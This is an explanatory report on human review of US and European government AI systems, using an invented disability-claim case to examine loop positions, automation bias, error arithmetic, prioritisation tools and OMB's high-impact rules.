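# Human review of government AI: personal data, critical infrastructure and policy decisions

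## What is human review of a government AI system?

Human review of a government AI system means that a person examines something the system has produced or is about to do, and can approve, change or reject it. Governments use such systems to sort benefit claims, screen job applicants, search records, defend computer networks and draft documents. Some are statistical programs that score each case. Others are large language models, which generate text in response to a written request. The usual safeguard is to keep "a human in the loop", a phrase that covers several different jobs. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds this safeguard across current American policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state bills that require human review.

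### One benefit claim and five chances to review it

In an invented case, a warehouse worker named Ruth Dale hurts her back in March, stops work and applies for a disability benefit. The agency uses an AI tool that summarises each file for a caseworker and recommends payment or refusal. In April, Dale's old employer pays her for holiday she never took. The tool classifies the payment as wages, which implies that she is still working, and recommends refusal.

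The earliest chance to prevent this came before the agency adopted the tool. Officials could have run it on several thousand old claims whose correct outcome they already knew. If enough of those files contained late holiday pay, the wrong refusals would have shown up as a cluster. Nobody can review Dale's own claim at this stage, since it does not exist yet, and a fault that is rare in the old files stays hidden. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for US federal agencies, requires agencies to report on this stage for deployed "high-impact" tools. These are roughly the tools whose output is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must state whether they tested the tool beforehand, assessed its impact and obtained an independent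 review.

Next, somebody has to decide which data the tool may process. Dale's file contains scans of her spine, her bank details and perhaps notes on a depression she had ten years ago. A privacy officer can block the tool from using those notes, but has to do so before it processes the file, because rejecting a bad recommendation later does not undo a disclosure. This review will not catch the mistake about the holiday pay, and could make it more likely if the officer withholds the payslip that says what the payment was for.

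The recommendation then reaches the caseworker, before the refusal goes out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, treats this as the most consequential moment for oversight, because a person can still stop the output before it does harm. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example close to Dale's, in which a welfare system detects a conflict between income records and the income a claimant declared. The system should alert an official and, where necessary, hand over the case. The EDPS warns, though, that a system may detect high uncertainty and still proceed unless its designers built in a way to hand over the case. In Dale's case, the tool may detect little uncertainty, because a payment from an employer is normally good evidence of work. It could therefore give a wrong answer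 a high confidence score.

If the caseworker signs the refusal, an auditor may still find the fault by sampling. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year and the holiday-pay fault spoils 2% of those refusals, 200 people in all. An auditor who draws 200 refusals at random, and reworks each one from the original documents, can expect to meet about four of the 200. The chance of meeting none is 0.98 to the power of 200, which is under 2%. So a modest sample will almost certainly expose the fault. The chance that it includes Dale's own claim is 200 in 10,000, again 2%. (An auditor who checks only that a caseworker signed each refusal will find nothing at all.)

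That leaves Dale herself, who knows what the April payment was and can say so on appeal. Her appeal depends on her learning that she has lost, and why, and the EDPS points out that people do not always know that an automated system has dealt with them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further and treats whether the affected person can still understand, question and reshape the decision as more important than the soundness of the official's judgement. Agencies do not always document the appeal process. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the State Department's updated public list gave no information about an established appeal process for two tools the department classed as high-impact. Appeals also reveal only the errors that hurt someone who complains, and a claimant whom the agency wrongly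 pays has no reason to complain.

### Reviewing an output and overseeing a system

A caseworker who spots the holiday pay and approves Dale's claim has reviewed an output. Her correction fixes that claim, but the tool will make the same mistake in other caseworkers' files. Forty caseworkers might each correct it without learning that the others had too.

Overseeing the system means noticing the forty corrections, tracing them to a common cause, and either making the supplier fix the tool or switching it off. The EDPS definition of human oversight covers both kinds of work, because under it at least one person monitors how the system operates, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) divides the work by when it happens, since people can watch in real time, check logs and audits periodically, or act in anticipation of problems.

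An agency can do one kind of review well and the other badly. Its overseers may check a tool's overall figures every month and find them excellent, and the tool can still refuse Dale. Another agency may have someone read every file but have nobody who knows how often the tool is wrong.

### In, on and over the loop

Most writers classify these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes the usual scheme, which has three positions.

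A person in the loop approves each decision. The Australian government's *Key terms* for AI agents describes someone who reviews the inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. This person can detect problems in an individual case, such as a misread date or a hardship that the rules don't account for. She will struggle to detect patterns across cases because she sees only the cases assigned to her, and she won't notice what the tool left out of its summary unless she opens the file.

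A person on the loop monitors the tool's decisions as they take effect and steps in when something unusual happens. He can notice a sudden jump in refusals or a case that triggers an alert, but he will probably miss Dale's case because the refusal looks like any other. Darapaneni and colleagues add that this arrangement depends on the person staying vigilant, which becomes harder over time.

A person over the loop sets the objectives and checks overall results. They can see, for example, that refusals have risen gradually since January or that one region fares worse than the rest, but they notice harm to an individual late, if at all. Datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, lists a related European term, "human in command", alongside the first two.

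A simple test of whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is whether decisions would stop if she were away for a week. If they would continue, she is on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws roughly the same distinction formally, counting a person as on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she could intervene to prevent, modify or override them.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* treats a person who must approve every output as part of the process, and holds that routine approval provides no oversight. On this account, real oversight would belong on the loop. Darapaneni and colleagues instead call in-the-loop control the strongest of the three positions but also the slowest, and they concede that it degrades into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. The disagreement is partly about labels, and on either view a signature does not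 prove that oversight took place.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would use the loop metaphor much more sparingly. It fits a remotely operated machine, where sensor readings flow back to the operator and instructions flow out to motors, but a benefit decision has no such return path. They also point out that in ordinary speech a colleague kept "in the loop" hears the news but need not act on it, so the phrase can suggest control where there is only information. They would instead ask what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention has any effect. Those are better questions, but official documents now use the loop terms, so readers have to know them.

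### Automation bias

Suppose that Dale's file includes a letter from her employer giving the date she stopped work. The caseworker has read the letter but still follows the tool's recommendation to refuse. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A caseworker who never received the letter has a different problem. She has no evidence to set against the recommendation, so training her to be more sceptical would not solve it.

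The bias can turn an advisory tool into one that decides in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a program that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, yet according to the EDPS they frequently followed the program's recommendation. That alone does not prove bias, since the program may often have been right, but an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer thought about the case before agreeing. The EDPS therefore wants agencies to presume that a system is operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to oversee it accordingly. In experiments, how strongly people defer to wrong advice varies with the task.

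### Three areas and their errors

Sensitive personal information includes health, finances and family circumstances. The US Department of Labor has an AI tool that removes personally identifiable information, and FedScoop reports that it is the only AI use the department classes as high-impact. The serious error for such a tool is failing to remove something it should. If it leaves a name in a document that is then released, a later correction can't undo the disclosure. To catch this error, a reviewer has to find information the tool didn't mark, which is harder than judging what it did mark.

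Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, transport and communications. Federal agencies' use of AI to manage or implement security controls for information systems borders on this area, and is so ordinary that OMB lets agencies report it in bulk. An error in these controls can spread faster than a person can review it. A control that wrongly blocks traffic may cut off a whole service at once, and could cause physical damage if it affects equipment that runs a power grid or water plant. Practitioners seem cautious for now. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant wanted people in the loop throughout the energy industry at first, moving to on the loop for some elements once confidence had grown.

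In policy decisions, the everyday uses of AI are drafting and summarising. OMB's bulk list includes first drafts of documents and briefings, and summaries of long reports. A bad summary can omit an objection that would have changed an official's mind. If the summary leads to a rule, that rule applies to everyone, and no individual receives a refusal letter that would prompt an appeal.

### How many uses there are

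The annual US inventory gives the best available figure for the scale of government AI use. Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70% from the year before, while GovExec gives 105% because it measured from an earlier 2024 tally of 1,757. The better base is the final 2024 inventory, which held 2,133 uses, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

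Even the 70% rise may overstate the growth in AI use. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting but had not majorly changed its use of AI. Without NASA in either year, the rise is about 50%. The total also includes tools that are not fully deployed. Roughly 9% of the entries are retired, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts nearly 60% of entries with a known status at the pilot or pre-deployment stage.

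The omissions are larger, because the count excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, AI components of national security systems, most basic and applied research, and uses that agencies may lawfully withhold from the public. OMB also lets agencies certify 20 common commercial uses collectively, unless a use is high-impact. Those 20 include the drafting, summarising and security work described above, so much of the AI used in policy work and on networks has no separate entry. Brookings notes that the inventories are self-reported and leave out anything deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025. Some agencies also report late. The Small Business Administration, which had used AI since at least 2021, published its first inventory in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting,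 GAO finds*.

An entry also does not give the number of outputs a system produces, which determines how many reviewers an agency would need. One "use case" may be a pilot with six users or a tool that handles every claim an agency receives.

### Must a person approve every consequential output?

Those who say yes can point to Dale's case. Sampling may improve the tool for next year's claimants, and an appeal may restore her money in the autumn, but only a check before the refusal takes effect can get her the money in time for her May rent. Approval also means that a court or a manager can ask an official who had the file for reasons. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* agreed that keeping a person in the loop is the current default.

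Opponents reply that the check is often only a formality. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer who handles about 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 studies in which people paired with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also cite Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms and argues that oversight policies let agencies justify adopting flawed ones. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture had called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts.

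These objections support different conclusions. The Agriculture official's complaint is about capacity and would apply even if reviewers caught every error. Spatola warns that review can become "procedural theater", but he wants agencies to keep it, test whether officials can still detect a tool's failures after long exposure to it, and give those officials a power to override that works in practice. The case for review therefore depends largely on how often reviewers catch errors under real conditions, and on whether staff would prevent more harm by spending the same hours on testing and sampling.

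In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and lighter approaches where it is low. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which uses are high-risk, and those decisions are contested. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US federal government's human resources agency, said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that requires stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Whether that use is low-risk depends on how much the hiring manager relies on the software's output, which can't be determined from the category alone.

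## How does AI that analyses data differ in risk from AI that decides or manages?

Software described as supporting the evaluation of job applicants might gather their CVs, score them, recommend whom to interview or send out the rejections. These tasks carry different risks, and the standard way to distinguish them comes from research on pilots and plant operators that predates most AI policy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

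### Four stages of automation

The model splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The tools in this table are invented examples of ordinary types.

| Stage | At a benefits agency | At a water utility | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pulls wage records and medical letters into the claim file | Collects pressure and chlorine readings | Interprets, chooses and acts |
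| Analysing it | Summarises the file, or estimates the chance that the claimant is working | Predicts tomorrow's demand, or flags a probable leak | Chooses and acts |
| Choosing an action | Recommends refusal | Recommends closing a valve | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Carrying it out | Stops the payment | Closes the valve | Watches, and reverses what can still be reversed |

Analysis tools work at the first two stages and automated management at the last two. The output of automated management takes effect unless someone stops it. The tool that recommended refusing Ruth Dale's disability claim falls between them, since it chose an action and left a caseworker to take it. The experimental evidence suggests that such a tool belongs closer to automated management, even though a person signs the letter.

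The degree of automation can also vary within a stage. At the decision stage, a tool may list several options, recommend one, or choose one and proceed unless somebody vetoes it within the hour. The caseworker is "in the loop" when she must approve a recommendation and only "on the loop" when she can veto a choice, though the two can look identical on her screen.

### What changes when software chooses the action

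Psychologists call the main finding the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People with more automation perform better and have less work while it functions, and they do worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply to critics from 2020, rest the claim on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage.)

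Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take the task back. People with more automation also tended to know less about what the system was doing.

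The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The average rose to +0.68 in routine work and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers favour the explanation that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps when they suddenly have to manage alone.

The size of this result, −0.90, is somewhat doubtful, though its direction is more trustworthy. Few of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the researchers singled out the six only after the main analysis. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students doing simulated tasks.

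The finding suggests that the form of the AI's output matters in Dale's claim. A caseworker who receives a summary of the file still has to work out whether Dale meets the rules, and may notice as she does so that an April payment doesn't fit with a March injury. If she receives the word "refuse", she only has to decide whether to disagree. This is an inference, because nobody in those experiments handled benefit claims, and a breakdown is easier to notice than a recommendation that is wrong without any obvious sign.

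The main challenge to the lumberjack model is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room. A computerised procedure system gave the operators different degrees of help. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of faults, and it improved their results on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model has little to offer the designers of complex systems.

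Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but in the study a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. The study also did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. When asked directly, the operators gave answers that fitted the lumberjack effect.

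The point about the valve is convincing for human review, because a reviewer's job is to catch the tool's own mistakes. But more automation may well help when the equipment is faulty and the tool is sound, a situation a utility will meet often. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found compatible results in another complex control setting, where workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

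Wickens and colleagues say the effect's relevance to real workplaces needs more research. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning, on the other side, doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in a complex system, because its behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts. An agency therefore can't look up a safe degree of automation. It has to test its own staff with its own tool, including when the tool is wrong.

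Generative AI makes the older results harder to apply. When a caseworker asks a chatbot to read a file and write the decision letter, the chatbot finds the relevant information, weighs it and chooses the outcome. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that such systems automate all four stages at once. They note that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in bounded tasks, and that nobody yet knows whether those effects persist, intensify or change when untrained people use a tool for any task they choose.

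### Time, reversibility and reach

Speed matters mainly because it affects how much time people have to intervene. Suppose a benefits system suspends payments in a batch on Friday evening and the bank acts on the batch on Monday at noon. The software took seconds, but a supervisor still has Monday morning to notice that it suspended ten times the usual number of people. A controller that closes a valve as soon as it computes an answer leaves no time to intervene. With an analysis tool, the time depends on how soon the official acts, which may be a month after a planning forecast but only seconds after a recommendation to an ambulance dispatcher.

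Whether harm can be reversed depends more on the action than on the type of software. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly suspended, but it can't give back a flat the claimant lost in the meantime. A utility that sends out water with too little chlorine cannot recall what people have already drunk. Analysis can also do permanent damage, for example when a redaction tool misses a name.

The number of people affected doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of AI. A faulty pump controller may affect a whole district at once. A wrong decision on one claim affects one household, but the same fault can recur in thousands of claims. An analysis tool may affect the most people, since a wrong forecast of pupil numbers can distort the budget of every school in a region.

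Errors in automated management are usually easier to see than errors in analysis because they cause visible events, such as a power cut, an overflowing tank or a complaint from a claimant. A bad forecast or summary often causes no such event. The official makes a reasonable decision based on wrong information, and the file shows that a person exercised judgement. Officials therefore tend to have more time to correct errors in analysis but less reason to suspect them.

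### Estimating the harm

A simple formula helps to compare the two:

expected harm = outputs × error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per error

If an eligibility tool handles 100,000 cases a year and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 2,000 errors. If caseworkers catch 60% of those errors, 800 people still receive a wrong decision.

A controller that adjusts a water network every five minutes acts 105,120 times a year. If 0.01% of those actions are wrong, it makes about 10 errors a year. Each takes effect before anyone reviews it, so human review prevents none of them.

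On these invented figures, the controller is 200 times as accurate as the eligibility tool and leaves far fewer errors uncorrected, even though nobody reviews it. It does more expected harm only if one of its errors costs over 76 times as much as a wrong decision on a claim, or about $228,000 if a wrong decision costs $3,000. Five minutes of slightly low pressure costs almost nothing, but a burst main under a hospital could cost much more than $228,000.

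By the same formula, if caseworkers caught 80% of errors instead of 60%, the number of wrong decisions would halve to 400. At the utility, however, an engineer who reads the log the next morning can't prevent any of the previous day's errors. The utility has to make errors less frequent or limit the damage from each one, for instance with a mechanical stop on how far the valve can move. It could also delay the larger adjustments until somebody has had time to object.

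### When errors share a cause

The multiplication is a fair guide when errors are scattered and each costs about the same. A common cause can upset both assumptions.

Suppose that all the controller's errors come from one pressure sensor, which sticks once in ten years. To produce the same average of 10.5 wrong actions a year, the stuck sensor has to cause about 105 in a row. At one every five minutes, that takes eight and three-quarter hours. The controller makes no errors for nine years, and in the tenth it pumps water into a full tank from midnight until 8:45 a.m. The loss is far more than 105 times the loss from one wrong action, because the tank can withstand five minutes of overfilling but not a whole night. The long-run error rate is still 0.01%, but a utility that had planned for ten small mistakes a year would be unprepared for this failure.

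The share of errors caught has the same weakness. Suppose 1,200 of the eligibility tool's 2,000 errors are misread dates, which caseworkers always spot, and 800 come from late holiday pay, which they never spot. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but review does not protect someone in Dale's position at all. A second caseworker with the same training and the same incomplete file would also miss all 800. If she instead had an independent 60% chance of catching each of those errors, only 320 would get through.

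An agency therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its reviewers miss, as well as how many. One advantage of a shared cause is that, once someone finds it, a single repair could remove all 800 holiday-pay refusals.

### Is analysis the safer kind?

AI that analyses data is often less risky than AI that decides or manages. If a tool flags a probable leak, an engineer has time to inspect the pipe herself and decide what to do, so a false alarm wastes her afternoon. If the tool had shut off the street's water because of the same false alarm, a few hundred people would have lost their supply.

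But the engineer visits only the places the tool has flagged. If the tool misses a leak, she receives no output to reject, so her review cannot catch the error.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) shows how easily experienced people can overlook something that a system leaves out. Pilots used a support system to choose an airport. In one scenario the AI favoured Hanover, but the system held no information about air traffic there. The researchers tested four versions of the system, one of them without AI, on eight pilots each. Depending on the version, between one and six of the eight chose Hanover without considering traffic, 14 pilots out of 32 in all.

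Groups of eight are too small for exact conclusions about which design is best. Still, these pilots needed to think of a question that was not on the screen, which contained no false statement for them to spot.

A summary can mislead a caseworker in the same way. Suppose the summary of Dale's file reports the April payment correctly but leaves out her employer's letter. The caseworker could check every sentence against the original documents and find each one accurate. To discover the omission, the caseworker would have to read the whole file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

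### How a ranking settles cases

Prioritisation tools routinely leave some cases out. An agency with more cases than its staff can handle ranks them by urgency or risk, and staff start at the top. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, find this approach in emergency care, child welfare and schools. In their deliberately simplified account, everyone ranked above the cut-off gets the resource, people in the group where it runs out share what is left, and everyone below has no chance of getting it.

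Moon and Guha discuss scarce services such as housing support, but investigators' time is similarly scarce. A hypothetical child-protection agency receives 10,000 reports a year and can investigate 2,500. A tool places 1,000 reports in the high band, 3,000 in the middle and 6,000 in the low band. Investigators look into every report in the high band and use their remaining 1,500 investigations on the middle band, where each report has a one-in-two chance of being investigated. They don't investigate any reports in the low band.

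Suppose that 500 of the reports concern a child in serious danger. The tool puts 350 in the high band, 90 in the middle and 60 in the low. Investigators will reach all 350 and about 45 of the 90, or 395 children out of 500. If they had picked 2,500 reports at random, they would have reached about 125. The ranking is much better than chance, so an agency that abandoned it would leave more children in danger.

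The tool has nevertheless settled the outcome for the 60 in the low band. An investigator who visits a high-band family can record that the tool exaggerated the danger. If the tool underestimates the danger to a child in the low band, the agency finds out only when somebody reports the child again or something terrible happens. An agency that judges the tool by the cases its staff investigated will therefore learn about false alarms in detail but find no misses in the low band.

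Staff cuts leave the lower bands worse off. If the agency can investigate only 1,500 reports, the high band loses nothing, but the middle band's chance of investigation falls from 50% to about 17%. Moon and Guha prove more generally that the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. Additional high-band reports have a similar effect. With the original 2,500 investigations, another 300 high-band reports would cut the middle band's chance from 50% to 40%, although nothing about the middle-band families had changed.

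Moon and Guha compare strict ranking with a weighted scheme, which gives every group a fixed share of the resource. The agency could move 500 investigations from the middle band to randomly chosen low-band reports. Investigators would reach about 30 endangered children in the middle band instead of 45, and about 5 in the low band instead of none. The total number of endangered children reached would fall from 395 to 385.

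Ten children is a heavy loss to accept for a fairer-looking distribution, but the agency also gains information. Finding 5 serious cases among 500 low-band reports would suggest that around 60 are hidden among the 6,000, a number the agency had no other way to estimate. Investigators could also look for what those cases have in common. Whether this justifies the loss depends on how much the agency can improve the tool with what it learns. A smaller random sample would reduce the loss but give a rougher estimate.

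### When to treat an analysis tool as a deciding one

The most useful test of whether a tool advises or decides is what happens to a case it scores low if nobody takes further action. If the agency closes low-band reports after 30 days, the score decided those cases, whatever the agency calls the tool. If an official still reads each report before closing it, the score may be only advice.

By this test, a single tool can both advise and decide. The child-protection ranking decides low-band cases but only advises on high-band ones, because investigators visit those families and form their own view. An agency that classifies the whole tool as "decision support" will probably assign its reviewers to the high-band cases, which a person would have looked at anyway.

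A tool isn't advisory just because officials have formal access to the evidence. An official with the complete file and forty minutes can use a summary as a starting point, but if she has only four minutes, the summary will settle most cases even though she could open the file. The agency can check for this by giving officials old cases in which the scores or summaries have been deliberately altered but the underlying evidence has not. If their decisions change with the alterations, the tool is deciding more than its label suggests. The EDPS's presumption about heavy reliance would lead to a similar conclusion, and the "principal basis" test in US federal policy concerns a related question.

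Whether software should be treated as a decision-maker depends on how it is used. Without that test, this reasoning could apply to almost any software, since even a search engine or a spreadsheet sorted by date leaves things out. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) takes this approach when it calls for risk management in proportion to the risk expected from the intended use. A clerk whose search misses a memo can try another word, and little may depend on the memo, but a child whose report lands in the low band may have no other route to an investigator.

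If the child-protection agency treated the low band as a set of decisions, a named manager would have to approve the cut-off and answer for it. Staff would read a random sample of the closed reports, and the agency would tell the teacher or neighbour who made a report that nobody was going to visit, so that they could call again.

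## Which AI uses must US federal agencies put under human oversight?

US federal agencies must put an AI use under human oversight if it is "high-impact" under M-25-21, the memorandum on accelerating federal AI use that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. Each agency judges for itself which of its uses are high-impact. Agencies also have to judge whether their AI tools advise or decide, because this determines which safeguards they must provide.

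The memorandum covers executive departments, the military departments and independent regulators. It does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules, though OMB encourages them to follow the same practices. OMB also says the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so if an agency ignored it, a claimant like Ruth Dale would have to sue under another law.

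On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. According to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), agencies do not have to reissue older documents, and the new term covers the same technology for now.

### What counts as high-impact

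A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of six interests:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
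- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information the government has marked as sensitive or classified

The list includes personal data and infrastructure but has no separate entry for policy work. A tool that summarises public comments on a proposed rule would qualify only if its summary were a principal basis for the rule and the rule affected one of the six interests.

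OMB also presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact. They include the safety-critical functions of infrastructure, medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, and the hiring and firing of federal staff. The list also includes decisions on requests for critical benefits, so Dale's agency would start by presuming that its tool is high-impact.

To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. Every agency must appoint this senior official, who can reverse the determination at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

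The list is awkwardly drafted. OMB applies the presumption to listed uses of AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this wording requires an agency to find that the AI's output is a principal basis before the presumption applies. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB applies the presumption to any use in a listed category. That reading makes more sense, because the literal one would leave the agency little to rebut.

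### What the label requires

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment and plan for the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
3. Monitor the tool for poor performance and harm, with periodic human review where feasible.
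4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The fifth practice takes up two sentences and 39 words. The first sentence reads: "Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." The second requires a fail-safe against significant harm, when practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. (A note accepts that some safety mechanisms have to act before anyone can approve them.)

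OMB does not define "suitable" human oversight. An agency could have a caseworker approve every refusal, or send refusals automatically while a manager monitors the totals, and argue that either arrangement complies. The oversight clause doesn't limit a reviewer's caseload or require that the reviewer be able to open the original documents or overrule the tool. This gives an auditor very little to check, though some vagueness is reasonable in a text that has to cover both hospital software and door locks.

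An agency can also keep a high-impact tool running without following every practice. The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Where possible, the agency should let people who deal with the tool opt out of the pilot, and it should still apply the practices where practicable.

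Agencies had 365 days to document that they were following the practices. After 3 April 2026, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

### What OMB changed from 2024

M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration known as M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Friedler (2026) treats both as civil rights protections and traces them to earlier research and advocacy on the harms of AI. The 2024 version had separate labels for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, but it already used the principal-basis test. The differences that matter most for human review are these:

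| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rebut a presumption | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| When OMB receives the determination | Within 30 days | On request |
| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions the AI may not take without additional human involvement | The agency ensures "suitable" oversight |
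| Operator training | Must combat problems such as automation bias | Must cover interpreting outputs and managing risks |
| Periodic human review | At least once a year, and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Notice of an adverse decision | The agency notifies the person, if the AI is rights-impacting | Not among the seven practices |

(The table of deadlines at the end of M-25-21 also lists determinations among the things agencies report directly to OMB, which doesn't quite match the main text.)

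Of the requirements OMB dropped, the most useful was that agencies identify decisions AI may not make alone. If Dale's agency had a written rule that its tool may never refuse a claim without a caseworker, an auditor could have searched the records for refusals that no caseworker handled. An auditor has no such rule to check when the requirement is for "suitable" oversight.

In 2024, OMB required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and gave the denial of benefits as an example. The 2025 practices no longer require this notice. Dale should still have a route to human review under them, but she may not know that there was an AI tool whose reasoning she could challenge.

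### Why everything turns on "principal basis"

Agencies can seldom credibly argue that a decision is unimportant. Refusing a disability benefit, for example, clearly has a significant effect on the claimant. An agency that wants to avoid the label will therefore usually argue that the AI's output was not a principal basis for the decision, and the easiest evidence to offer is that a person made the final choice.

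OMB allows for this argument but does not accept it automatically. It says in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, because the AI's output may not be a principal basis for the result. But it also says in the main text that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". It refers to "a" principal basis, which implies that a decision can have several, so a tool's recommendation can still be one of them when a caseworker also relies on a doctor's letter.

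The test is troubling because an agency can avoid the safeguards by relying on a review whose quality it then no longer has to check. If Dale's agency decides that its caseworkers' review keeps the tool outside the definition, it has no duty under the seven practices to test the tool, train the caseworkers or monitor the errors that get past them.

A single label also has to cover every official who uses the tool. Suppose 30 of the agency's 40 caseworkers read each file and write their own reasons, while the other ten sign whatever the tool recommends. If all 40 handle the same number of claims, the tool in effect decides a quarter of them. OMB doesn't specify how many such decisions make the whole use high-impact.

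A broader test would also have drawbacks. If it covered every output that influenced an official, the people qualified to review a benefits tool would spend their time on impact assessments for spelling checkers. Some threshold is necessary, but this one is difficult because it depends on an official's private reasoning.

### The hiring memo of August 2026

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) interpreted the threshold in more detail in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). OPM wants agencies to use more AI, and it begins by warning that their failure to adopt it may be harming the efficiency and quality of hiring. OPM consulted OMB, but the interpretation is OPM's own. It applies only to hiring, and M-25-21 takes precedence if the two conflict.

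To determine whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision, an agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision. OPM calls this inquiry "functional, not formal". The output is generally not a principal basis if the justification is the official's own judgement of the record. But if the decision rests on the output, the output is a principal basis even when an official signs off. OPM adds that the documents have to show independent judgement, not merely assert that someone reviewed the output.

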